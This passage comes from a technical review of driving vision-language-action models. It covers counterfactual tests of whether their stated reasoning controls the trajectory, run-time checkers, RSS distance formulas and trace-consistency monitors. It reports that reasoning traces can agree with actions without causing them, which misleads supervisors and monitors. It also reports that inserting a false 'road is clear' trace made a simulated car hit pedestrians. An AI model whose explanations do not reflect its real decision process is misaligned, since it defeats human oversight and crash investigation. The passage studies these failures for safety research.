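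Driving-specific training does not help with everything. In Mammen and colleagues' test, Alpamayo did best on objects and worst on driving theory. Dolphins, a driving model trained mainly on a different set of recordings, scored only 8.8 on behaviour questions in DriveBench, the lowest of all 12 models. A carmaker would therefore need to check any trained model on roads and cameras absent from its training data.

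Retrieval can supply knowledge a model lacks, as DiLu's memory of past scenes did on the simulated motorway. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) similarly gives the model recorded facts about the scene and instructions suited to each kind of question. This should help most with rules and familiar situations.

Giving a VLM distances measured by other software seems more promising than improving the wording of its prompt. DriveVLM-Dual, for example, adds coordinates from a 3D detector to the prompt. There is less evidence that giving a VLM lidar and radar data directly helps. ObsDriveBench includes both, but its overall improvement came from training and does not show how much each sensor contributed.

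Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that uses the model's attention to emphasise the relevant parts of an image. It raised Alpamayo's score on driving theory from 45.5% to 52.9% and on objects from 50.0% to 58.0%, but lowered its score on distance and heading from 9.5% to 5.4%. On driving theory, Alpamayo's confidence became less reliable even though its accuracy improved. The method usually added less than a second per question, but it added up to three seconds for one model on the distance questions. That delay could be acceptable when a car approaches a road closure slowly, but the car has less than a second in total to respond to the pedestrian behind the lorry.

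## Whether the stated reasoning controls the car

Suppose a car stops at the road closure and its reasoning trace reads "Stop for the worker holding up a stop paddle". The trace matches the action, but the paddle may not have influenced the stop. The VLM could have written that sentence from the camera image while the action expert, using the same image, separately braked for a pedestrian in the lane. Such a car might also stop when the worker turned the paddle to "SLOW", and no one could tell that from the trace.

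A reasoning trace that doesn't control the trajectory can mislead people who use it to supervise or investigate the car. After a crash, an engineer might read that the model mistook a red light for a green one and retrain it on traffic lights, even though the trajectory never depended on that sentence. A supervisor who reads that the car has noticed a worker might wait too long before stepping in. Monitors that compare the trace with the trajectory can be misled in the same way.

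### Agreement and causal influence

Agreement is how often the action described in the trace matches the trajectory. Causal influence is how much the trajectory changes when somebody changes the trace and nothing else:

influence = D(a(o, z′), a(o, z))

Here o is the images and other inputs, z is the model's own trace, z′ is a replacement trace, a is the resulting trajectory, and D measures the distance between two trajectories. If the model doesn't use its trace, the influence is zero for every replacement, no matter how often the trace and trajectory agree.

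Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call a model faithful in the strict sense if the images affect the action only through the reasoning trace, with each step producing the next. They show that a trace that contradicts itself or the action proves the model is not faithful in this sense, because each step would have to fit the one before it and the action would have to fit the last step. A consistent trace does not prove that the model is faithful, since the model can write one and still compute the action in another way. Alpamayo could do this because its action expert also receives the VLM's representation of the images directly.

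The researchers also used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each reasoning trace fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often brought the trajectory closer to the human driver's even when the trace stayed the same or got worse, so better driving evidently doesn't require better explanations. The comparison could not measure how much the traces influenced the trajectories, because the researchers did not replace any traces.

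Training for consistency has the same limit. Foutter and colleagues built a critic, Pinocchio, that scores whether the reasoning trace fits the images and whether each step follows from the last, and they used the score as a training reward. This goes further than NVIDIA's reward for agreement between reasoning and action. On edited images of rare situations, the resulting model was 1.6 times as responsive to the change as a leading model. The result is encouraging, but by their own argument a high consistency score cannot establish how the model computed its action.

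### How VLADriveBench replaces the trace

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) measured both whether a model's stated reasoning agrees with its driving and whether the reasoning influences the driving. They tested the released versions of ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA. ORION answers three questions in text, about the scene, the important objects and the right action, before it plans a trajectory. The two Alpamayo models each write a single sentence.

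Each scenario in the agreement test contained one relevant object: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three LLMs labelled the action described in each trace by majority vote, and their labels closely matched a person's on 200 samples. Software then checked whether the trace was compatible with the planned speed, resolving ambiguous phrases such as "maintain speed" in the model's favour. It averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light did not dominate the score.

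| Situation | ORION | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane, under 10 m away | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing, under 10 m away | 92% | 40% | 47% |
| Stopped car in the lane, 10 to 20 m away | 92% | 64% | 13% |
| Red light, under 10 m away | 77% | 87% | 96% |

ORION's agreement was at least 74% in every situation, while the Alpamayo models' agreement varied greatly. Much of their low agreement has a harmless explanation. The Alpamayo models braked early and were already crawling well before the obstacle, but their traces still called for braking. An observer would probably not call such a trace false.

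To measure the trace's influence, the researchers replaced it and kept all other inputs, including the images, the same. For Alpamayo, they ran the VLM over the new trace, so that the action expert received the same internal representations it would have if the model had written that trace itself. They used two empty roads, one urban and one suburban, where no obstacle could explain why the car slowed down.

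As a control, the researchers extracted each model's own reasoning trace and reinserted it the same way they had inserted the replacements. Alpamayo's predicted trajectories stayed identical and ORION's changed by less than 2 millimetres, so inserting text did not itself disturb the models.

### ORION: high agreement, but not because of the meaning

The table shows how different texts affected ORION on the empty urban road. The middle column gives the average change in the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds. The last column comes from separate closed-loop runs, in which the simulated car followed the resulting trajectories.

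| Inserted text | Change in planned distance | Average speed when driving |
|---|---|---|
| ORION's own text | 0.00 m | 6.45 m/s |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.19 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.22 m | 8.18 m/s |
| One of ORION's own texts that had made it brake | −0.43 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m | 5.41 m/s |
| The word "depicts" repeated 150 times per answer | −3.72 m | 3.53 m/s |

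Text about a pedestrian blocking the lane made the car go faster. The text that slowed it down was a recommendation to keep speed and follow the lane, and it slowed the car just as much when its words were shuffled into nonsense. Repeating "depicts", a word that appeared in all of ORION's traces on this road, slowed the car far more than any sentence did.

The text therefore affects ORION's trajectory, but not through its meaning. ORION's reasoning traces and actions probably match because both depend on the same images. Unfamiliar surroundings are unlikely to explain this result, since ORION's training data also came from CARLA.

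ORION's text also contradicted itself in 14% of the 126 traces that the researchers inspected by hand, compared with less than 0.2% for the Alpamayo models. When ORION was close to a red light and mentioned it, it named the right colour only 54% of the time. An investigator who read "green" in ORION's log for a red light would have found a real error, but correcting the word would not reliably have made the car stop.

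### Alpamayo 1.5: an imaginary car slows the real one

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On the same empty road, the researchers inserted a sentence at every step and compared the distance driven after 5.9 seconds with the distance in a normal run. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals from seven runs.

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance over 2 s | Change in distance driven after 5.9 s |
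|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.00 m | −0.6 m (−1.2 to 0.0) |
| Road clear, accelerate | +0.08 m | +0.2 m (−0.6 to 1.1) |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | −0.35 m | −14.9 m (−21.9 to −7.9) |
| Stopped car in the lane, stop | −0.39 m | −20.1 m (−23.0 to −17.1) |

The sentence about a stopped car, which did not exist, shortened the drive by 20.1 metres and lowered the car's average speed by 3.4 m/s. The instruction to accelerate made the planned path slightly longer but made no clear difference to the distance driven, except on the suburban road. There, Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning repeatedly referred to speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car got stuck in all four normal runs. It finished all four runs in which the instruction was inserted.

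Alpamayo R1 changed its planned path in the same directions as version 1.5, but much less. The stopped car shortened R1's path by 7 centimetres, compared with 39 for version 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewarded version 1.5 for agreement between its reasoning and actions. The released R1 had no reinforcement learning. Their explanation is plausible, but version 1.5 also has a stronger VLM and more training data, so the comparison does not show which change caused the difference.

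### A false "road is clear" with someone on the road

In the most important test, researchers put an obstacle in the simulated road and kept inserting a false sentence saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped every time without the sentence, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four. The sentence had no effect on how Alpamayo 1.5 responded to a stopped car filling the lane.

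Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the visual input when an obstacle is small or off to the side, but not when it dominates the image. Four trials per condition are very few to support this. A car that crashed half the time would have a 6% chance of completing four trials without a crash. The difference between four crashes and three is also no evidence that the pedestrian's position mattered.

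The false sentence also appeared at every step, which is harsher than most natural errors because a model that misses the worker in one image may detect them in the next. Still, some natural errors last, as the imaginary speed bumps did, and glare can hide someone for several seconds.

The test shows that developers face a trade-off. If the text influences the action, an investigator can learn something from the trace about why the car acted, but a hallucination in the text can also cause a crash. ORION's design limits that danger, but its trace explains little. The protection is also incomplete, since meaningless text slowed ORION considerably. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting hallucinations before they reach the part of the model that computes the trajectory, or limiting how far the text can affect decisions that matter for safety.

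### CausalDriveBench found no influence

*CausalDriveBench* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. Its main test has 7,285 questions about recorded street scenes from nuScenes, such as which road users affect the car's behaviour and what would change if a light turned red. Across 13 models, accuracy had almost no correlation with trajectory error (−0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered only 37% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing, but planned better trajectories than most other models. Answering questions and driving therefore seem to be separate skills, but comparing models cannot show whether the text influences the trajectory within a single model.

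A smaller experiment tested whether the stated reasoning affects the trajectory. In one nuScenes scene, the car was accelerating through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with each of five texts in turn, which called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text had influenced the trajectory, the five trajectories should have spread out. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectories stayed together, even when the researchers withheld both the images and the car's past motion. The trajectories of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, spread out once the images were removed.

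Removing the reasoning altogether also barely changed Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory as long as it had the images and past motion.

This is much weaker evidence than the rest of the benchmark. It covers a single scene, and the researchers judged the result from plotted paths without giving distances. It is also suspicious that the model didn't respond to the inserted text even when it had neither images nor past motion. Either the action expert ignores the text, or the inserted text never reached it. Putting the model's own text back would not distinguish these explanations, because nothing would change in either case. The researchers would have to check that a different sentence changes the internal representations the action expert receives, and they don't report doing so.

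### Replacing, deleting and rewording the trace on real images

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, offers a better comparison. They tested the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA on 349 real driving events from an NVIDIA dataset whose format matches Alpamayo's normal input. They also had ORION and AutoVLA drive 799 scenes from a different dataset.

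The researchers changed each trace in several ways. As a control, they also paraphrased it, because a model may react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. They then subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = D(a_changed, a_own) − D(a_paraphrase, a_own)

For example, if negating a decision moves the trajectory by 0.8 metres on average and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 metres, the effect of the meaning is 0.6 metres. The table gives these effects for the NVIDIA recordings, averaged over the whole trajectory. For scale, the last row shows how far the trajectory moved when the cameras showed nothing.

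| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.667 m | 0.219 m | 0.005 m |
| Replace it with meaningless symbols | 0.440 m | 0.027 m | 0.098 m |
| Use the decision from another scene | 0.112 m | 0.070 m | 0.475 m |
| Negate the decision | 0.037 m | 0.101 m | 0.600 m |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.261 m | 0.483 m | 0.639 m |
| Blank the camera images | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

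AutoVLA depended more on having some text than on what the text meant, and ORION behaved similarly on the other dataset. Alpamayo 1.5 depended more on the meaning. Deleting its text had practically no more effect than paraphrasing it, but changing the decision stated in the text moved the trajectory by about half a metre or more. Even the largest of these effects was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

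Another test checked whether unedited traces predicted steering, using traces that mentioned a movement to the left or right. AutoVLA's trajectory ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 cases on the NVIDIA recordings and 187 of 202 on the other dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121, no better than chance.

This result is worrying, but the test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models. Their traces often describe a small nudge within the lane. If the car moves half a metre to the left while the road bends to the right, its path will still end well to the right, and the test will count the trace as wrong. AutoVLA's stated left and right movements ended a median of 7 metres apart on the second dataset, which suggests many were full turns. Measuring the endpoint relative to the centre of the lane would be fairer.

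AutoVLA is another example of why agreement between the stated reasoning and the car's actions is poor evidence that the reasoning controls them. The direction it stated was usually right, but changing the meaning of its text affected the driving less than deleting the text did.

In another test, the researchers used image-editing software to remove the object named in a trace as the reason for an action, then ran the model again. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, so the text did depend on the images, but the trajectory did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it was nudging left because of another vehicle, but its planned path hardly changed.

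An investigator could use the same method after a crash. If removing the paddle from the recorded images doesn't change the planned stop, the paddle was probably not the reason for it, even if that is the reason given in the trace.

### What could explain the conflict

Part of the disagreement arises because one test deleted the reasoning text and another replaced it. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning had little effect in *CausalDriveBench*, which matches the 0.005 metres in the KAIST study. A correct trace may repeat what the action expert already gets from the images, so deleting it changes little, while a false trace adds a contradiction. The small effect of deletion also fits the idea that much of the benefit of reasoning comes from training with the labels. But the difference between deleting and replacing text cannot explain the whole disagreement, because *CausalDriveBench* also replaced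 the text and still found no effect.

Alpamayo 1.5's text could well affect the car's speed more than its steering, which would explain another part of the difference between these results. The sentences VLADriveBench inserted into Alpamayo concerned only stopping and accelerating, and its strongest results are about speed, while the coin-toss result at KAIST is about steering. However, one of CausalDriveBench's five texts called for emergency braking, which should have shortened the trajectory too.

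Unfamiliar simulator images probably made the effects in VLADriveBench larger. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Alpamayo was trained on real recordings, so it may interpret CARLA's images poorly and rely more on the text. They treat their effect sizes as upper limits, and the crashes with pedestrians might well be rarer with real images. But the KAIST researchers also found that the text influenced driving when they used real images in Alpamayo's normal format, so the simulator did not create the influence. Unfamiliar images also don't help explain CausalDriveBench's null result. Its images came from outside NVIDIA's dataset too, and withholding them should have made the text matter more.

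None of the three explanations accounts for why the model did not respond to the replaced texts in CausalDriveBench. The remaining possibilities are that the single scene was unusual or that the text was inserted incorrectly. Two studies with controls and many more runs or scenes deserve more weight, so Alpamayo 1.5's trace probably does influence its driving, especially its speed. It is still unknown how often a false trace would cause a crash with real images.

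### The experiment that would decide it

Researchers should run the same version of Alpamayo 1.5 on the same scenes, both in real images and in a CARLA reconstruction. They would test each scene with the model's own reasoning trace, a paraphrase of it, no text, a false decision about speed, and a false decision about steering. They would measure changes in speed separately from movement within the lane, and confirm that each inserted text reached the action expert. The scenes should include CausalDriveBench's green light, with its original five texts.

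If false braking instructions slow the car in both kinds of images but false steering instructions do not move it sideways, the text's effect depends on whether it concerns speed or steering. If the text affects driving much more in CARLA than in the other images, tests in the simulator have overstated the danger. If the five texts now produce five different trajectories at the green light, CausalDriveBench's null result most likely came from how it inserted the text.

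The test with the false sentence "road is clear" also needs to be run in a closed loop, ideally with AlpaSim's reconstructed streets. It should include far more than four runs, with pedestrians who are easy or hard to see and false sentences that last for one image, one second or the whole approach. NVIDIA is in the best position to run it because it has the model, the recordings and the simulator.

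## Checking each decision before the car carries it out

If a model wrongly states in its reasoning trace that the road is clear, the error does less harm when separate software checks the resulting trajectory before the car follows it. A complex model such as a VLA proposes a trajectory, and a simpler program, the checker, accepts it, alters it (for example, by lowering the speed), or rejects it and starts a fallback. Recognising a dangerous plan is usually easier than producing a good one, so the checker can use rules short enough for engineers to inspect. Waymo's robotaxis have a validation layer that does this, although the layer is partly AI-based.

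*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the basic cycle. At each step, a monitor predicts the states the planner's command would lead to. If any of them is unsafe or would prevent the vehicle from completing its route, the monitor rejects the command, and the vehicle slows down and follows its lane. The planner follows fixed rules, so the paper doesn't show how well the monitor would catch a foundation model's errors.

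### Four tests of a trajectory

To check for collisions, software moves an outline of the car along the planned trajectory and compares it with the predicted positions of other road users at each time step. This takes little computation, but the predictions can be wrong.

For lane boundaries, Yang and colleagues calculate how far the car could drift sideways before it corrects its course:

drift = uρ + u² / (2a)

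Here u is the sideways speed, ρ the response time and a the sideways deceleration that the tyres can provide. A car drifting at 0.5 m/s, with a response time of half a second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², would move another 0.3 metres sideways. In the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, an ordinary car has about 0.8 metres of room on each side, so it would pass the check.

The test of vehicle dynamics asks whether the tyres can deliver the planned movement. Braking and cornering share the same grip:

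√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

where a_x is the acceleration or braking, a_y the sideways acceleration in a bend, μ the friction coefficient and g gravity. A car at 14 m/s on a bend with a radius of 50 metres needs 3.9 m/s² just to stay on its path. On a dry road with μ = 0.8, it could still brake at 6.8 m/s². On a wet road with μ = 0.4, cornering would use up practically all of the grip. This test would also reject the braking at 23.2 m/s² that an LLM requested in Long and colleagues' experiment.

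Traffic rules are harder to check because the software has to interpret signs and signals. It can easily test whether a trajectory crosses a stop line, but it must also detect that the light is red. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, five of them after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo says in its post that its validation layer checks compliance with traffic laws, but not when it introduced the layer, so these cars may not have had it. Either way, a rule about school buses only works if the car recognises the bus and its extended stop arm.

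### The fallback, and why stopping can be dangerous

When no proposed trajectory passes the check, the car needs another plan. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a fail-safe plan as one that keeps the vehicle in safe states for a limited time, then brings it to a minimal risk condition and keeps it there. This condition is usually a standstill, preferably clear of traffic.

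The car should have a safe fallback plan ready before it needs one. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which deals with hidden parts of the road, the car follows an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever other road users could have moved by then. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback it found in the previous step. If the car starts in a safe state and the software never underestimates where others could go, a safe trajectory always exists. In practice, the software calculates where others could go by assuming they obey traffic rules, so a pedestrian who breaks those rules could step outside the area it considered.

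*AutoAgent0* (2026) first tries to replace a rejected plan with a verified recovery trajectory, such as a manoeuvre with several stages. While the car follows that trajectory, simpler checks for new hazards can interrupt it. If no trajectory passes verification, the system brakes without verifying that braking is safe. Braking is probably still the best option left, though it could cause a rear-end crash in fast traffic.

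A stopped car can also obstruct emergency crews and other traffic. FreightWaves reports that San Francisco's fire chief documented 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses in 2023 and said some had frozen at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026*, a less reliable source, describes several Waymo cars stalling and blocking junctions during a power cut in the city in late 2025.

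Moving to a safer place can be even worse. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it followed its programming to pull over after a collision and dragged her 20 feet. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, but checking the roadside first would not have revealed that a pedestrian was under the car.

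### How much distance is enough?

A checker needs a definition of a safe gap. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving technology company Mobileye, supplies one. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum following distance is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

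The symbols mean:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond.
- a_max is the most the rear car could accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply after responding.
- b_max is the hardest the front car could brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The formula covers a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car then brakes only moderately. For two cars at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a_max = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the result depends heavily on the response time:

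| Part of the calculation | Response in 0.1 s | Response in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the rear car covers before braking | 1.4 m | 15.4 m |
| Its braking distance | 25.2 m | 35.7 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | 12.1 m | 12.1 m |
| Minimum following distance | 14.5 m | 39.0 m |

The time a VLA takes to answer is a strong argument for a separate checker that can brake on its own. The accelerated Alpamayo 1.5 took almost a second on Jetson Thor, and a car that could brake only after the VLA had finished would need to stay about 39 metres behind the vehicle ahead. A fast checker could allow a much smaller gap, although a response time of 0.1 seconds is optimistic because it has to cover everything from the sensors to the brakes.

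*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks mathematical proofs, to show that cars following the RSS rules for distance ahead do not collide in its model of their motion. The researchers also turned the model into program code in a way that preserves the proof. RSS is meant to ensure only that a car never causes a crash, because no rule can protect a car from every other driver. For example, a car boxed in on all sides cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it.

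The proof also assumes that the measured distances and speeds are correct. If the real gap is 12 metres but the car measures 15, the checker would accept the gap with the shorter response time, even though it is 2.5 metres too small. An estimate that far off would still have counted as correct in Mammen and colleagues' test of VLMs' distance estimates. If the car doesn't detect the vehicle ahead, the checker has no gap to test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object.

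The other assumptions can fail too. The front car will stop faster than b_max allows if it hits a lorry, and the rear car may not be able to brake at b_min on snow.

### VLM-CASE: adjusting the limits to the weather

Yang and colleagues' VLM-CASE accounts for snow by using its VLM's labels to set the limits on following distance, braking and steering. Fixed software assigns a friction coefficient of 0.8 to dry roads, 0.4 to wet ones and 0.2 to snow. On snow, the car can therefore brake at only about 2 m/s². With this braking limit and a response time of 0.1 seconds, the minimum distance in the example above rises from 14.5 to about 41 metres. VLM-CASE adds a further margin when visibility is poor.

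In the hardest CARLA test, a car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. Each controller made 18 runs in each condition, and the table shows how many it completed without leaving its lane or stopping too close.

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, no safety limits | 100% | 50% | 6% |
| VLM-MPC, with steering added | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Limits fixed for a dry, clear day | 100% | 94% | 50% |
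| VLM-CASE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On snow, the controller with fixed limits usually kept enough distance from the car in front, but it braked and steered as if the road were dry and slid out of its lane. When Yang and colleagues let only the friction value adapt, the controller completed every run on snow.

The experiments did not include a controller that always assumed snow. Such a controller would probably have completed these runs too, but it would have driven needlessly slowly on dry roads. The VLM's main contribution is therefore to let the car drive normally when conditions are good.

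The labels were reliable only after further training. The VLM got all four labels right in 43% of test images before this training and in 98% after it. The trained version still labelled the road surface wrongly in about 0.6% of images. With a new label every two seconds, that would be roughly one wrong surface label every six minutes if errors occurred at random. Training and test images both came from CARLA, with snow added as a texture, so the error rate on real roads could be much higher. A sensible addition would be to tighten the limits after a single label but loosen them only after several matching ones.

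### Does the trajectory match the trace?

RSS can reject a trajectory that brings the car too close to another, but it doesn't use the VLA's reasoning trace. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a mismatch between the trace and the trajectory could serve as a warning. They collected 150 pairs of traces and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation and first judged the traces by hand. A third of the traces were unreliable, mostly because they described something the images did not support. Only 16 of the 42 traces that called for a lane change were reliable.

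The monitor was then tested on the 100 reliable traces. For 26 of them, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. In the best version of the monitor, software measures the trajectory relative to the lane on a detailed map, and an AI model, the judge, scores how well the trajectory matches the trace. In one scene, the trace called for a nudge to the left on a road that bent right. The trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, but it had moved left within the lane, as the trace stated.

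| Monitor | Mismatches detected | False alarms | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 of 26 (35%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 0.002 s |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 of 26 (81%) | 4 of 74 (5%) | Not measured |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 of 26 (81%) | 7 of 74 (9%) | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 of 26 (88%) | 16 of 74 (22%) | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 of 26 (88%) | 22 of 74 (30%) | 0.10 s |

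Jev, which chooses among given answers without writing text, was the only model that had a high detection rate and was nearly fast enough to check ten plans a second, but it also raised the most false alarms. At ten plans a second, even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds if errors were independent. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of Qwen's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered its detection rate from 88% to 60%.

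The lane-aware monitor also checks whether a trajectory matches its trace, not whether it is safe. Nine of the 100 trajectories were unsafe, and the monitor flagged seven of them whichever judge it used. It also flagged between 18 and 38 of the 91 safe ones, depending on the judge. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their traces, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have accepted them. Such a monitor would also accept a car that wrote "road is clear" and accelerated towards a pedestrian. Yu and colleagues removed such false traces by hand before the test, but a car cannot do this.

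### TRUST: catching a false trace early

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUST, which was built for this kind of error. TRUST checks whether the trace is true and whether it proposes a suitable action. A separate model with 4 billion parameters uses the camera images and the trace written so far to estimate the probability that the finished trace will be correct. If that probability is too low, TRUST favours next words that are more likely to lead to a correct trace.

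On 730 new traces from Alpamayo 1.5, TRUST flagged 86.4% of the incorrect ones and 10.3% of the correct ones. Its corrections raised the share of correct traces from 76% to 90%, but made 5.6% of the originally correct traces incorrect. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each trace was correct. When GPT-5.6 Sol judged traces from 100 of the scenes instead, TRUST flagged 71% of the incorrect ones, so the 86.4% figure depends partly on which model is the judge.

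Karnik and colleagues also let the corrected model drive in 888 simulated clips. The share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7% in 300 difficult clips, but only from 16.2% to 15.3% across all 888. Among the other 588, the number of clips with a collision must therefore have risen slightly, from 98 to 104. The researchers picked the difficult clips because the uncorrected car strayed far from the recorded path in them, so some of the improvement in its path could have come simply from running those clips again.

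TRUST added about 81% to the model's computing time, bringing it to about 2.3 seconds per step on a data-centre processor. It helps only if the trace influences the action. In a robot-arm model, TRUST corrected many false statements about what the gripper was holding, but the robot completed no more tasks than before. Correcting the trace is more likely to change the driving in Alpamayo 1.5, where the trace probably affects the car's speed.

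### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Companies disagree about how much of this checking a driving system needs. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". He says Waymo tried such systems and found they had too few safeguards. He argues that even the largest models hallucinate, and that a car can't take back a wrong movement the way a chatbot user can ask for another answer.

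Waymo's driverless experience makes the claim somewhat more credible, but the company has not published the safety threshold or the results of the systems that did not meet it. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo because of its head start.

Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end systems, but quotes no reply from them. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, interprets Waymo's post as aimed at Tesla, although the post doesn't name the company. Six months earlier, Tesla had said in testimony to the US Senate that cars using its supervised system drove 5.1 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of 699,000 (Republic World, *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China*, 2026). Drivers in these cars were supposed to correct the system's mistakes,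 so the figure doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

Tesla also says that its network is less opaque than "end-to-end" suggests. According to HackerNoon, a Tesla executive said in October 2025 that the network can output occupied space, objects, road boundaries, traffic controls and a decision in plain language. Wayve's LINGO-2 produces commentary alongside its trajectory. Such outputs help engineers find faults, but they stop a bad trajectory only if other software uses them to reject it. They also come from the same network that plans the trajectory, so if it misses an object, both the outputs and the trajectory may fail to account for it.

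NVIDIA's design is closer to Waymo's. NVIDIA says its system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end driving model alongside a classical safety stack. A diagram in NVIDIA's brief on Halos, its safety platform, shows guardrails that pass on either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also describes pairing Alpamayo with independent checks. NVIDIA supplies large driving models but evidently does not expect customers to rely on them alone.

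Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anything independent can overrule the network, not whether one network should plan the whole drive. The checker's sensors also matter. Two camera-based systems can both fail in the same glare, so a checker that uses lidar or radar has a better chance of catching the error. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains Tesla's reasoning that a car with cameras and enough computing power should be able to drive, because people manage with eyes and a brain. That may be right about driving in general, but a checker can still benefit from different sensors. To measure the checker's benefit, a company could run the same end-to-end model with and without it, then publish how many crashes the checker prevented and how often it intervened unnecessarily.

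### Which checks need a list of objects?

An end-to-end network may not produce a list of vehicles and pedestrians, but some checks can work without one.

| Check | What it needs besides the trajectory | Needs a list of objects? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Speed and tyre grip | No |
| Road boundaries | A map or the detected edge of the road | No |
| Collision with something stationary | A grid of occupied space, for example from lidar | No |
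| Collision with moving road users | Their positions, speeds and likely paths | Usually |
| RSS following distance | The gap to the vehicle ahead and its speed | Yes, at least that vehicle |
| Traffic rules | Signals, signs and who has priority | Often, including what the objects mean |
| Match between trace and trajectory | The trace and a lane map | Not for lane changes, but for claims such as "keep distance" |
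| TRUST | Camera images and the trace | No, but it relies on a trained model's judgement |

The checks that need no list are the easiest to make independent of the driving model, but they use the least information about the situation. At the road closure, checking the trajectory against a grid of occupied space would stop the car from hitting the worker holding the paddle. But if the worker stood at the side of the lane, a trajectory past them into the closed road could pass every check of dynamics, boundaries and collisions. To reject it, the checker would have to recognise the paddle. A developer could add a separate detector for people directing traffic and have the car stop whenever the detector's output conflicts with the VLA's, but each false alarm would leave the car stopped in the road.

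## Evidence needed before release

A run-time check only catches errors its designers prepared for, so before release a company has to decide whether the driving model and its checks are safe enough together. A mathematical proof would be the best evidence, but nobody can yet prove much about a model as large as a VLA.

### What formal verification can prove

A camera image of 448 by 280 pixels, the size Alpamayo-R1 uses, contains 376,320 colour values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has more than 900,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. A worker holding a stop paddle, for example, can appear in different positions, light and clothing. A network with billions of parameters can also respond differently to two images that look the same to a person, so a correct answer to one doesn't guarantee a correct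 answer to the other.

Formal verification replaces individual tests with a proof about a whole set of inputs:

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

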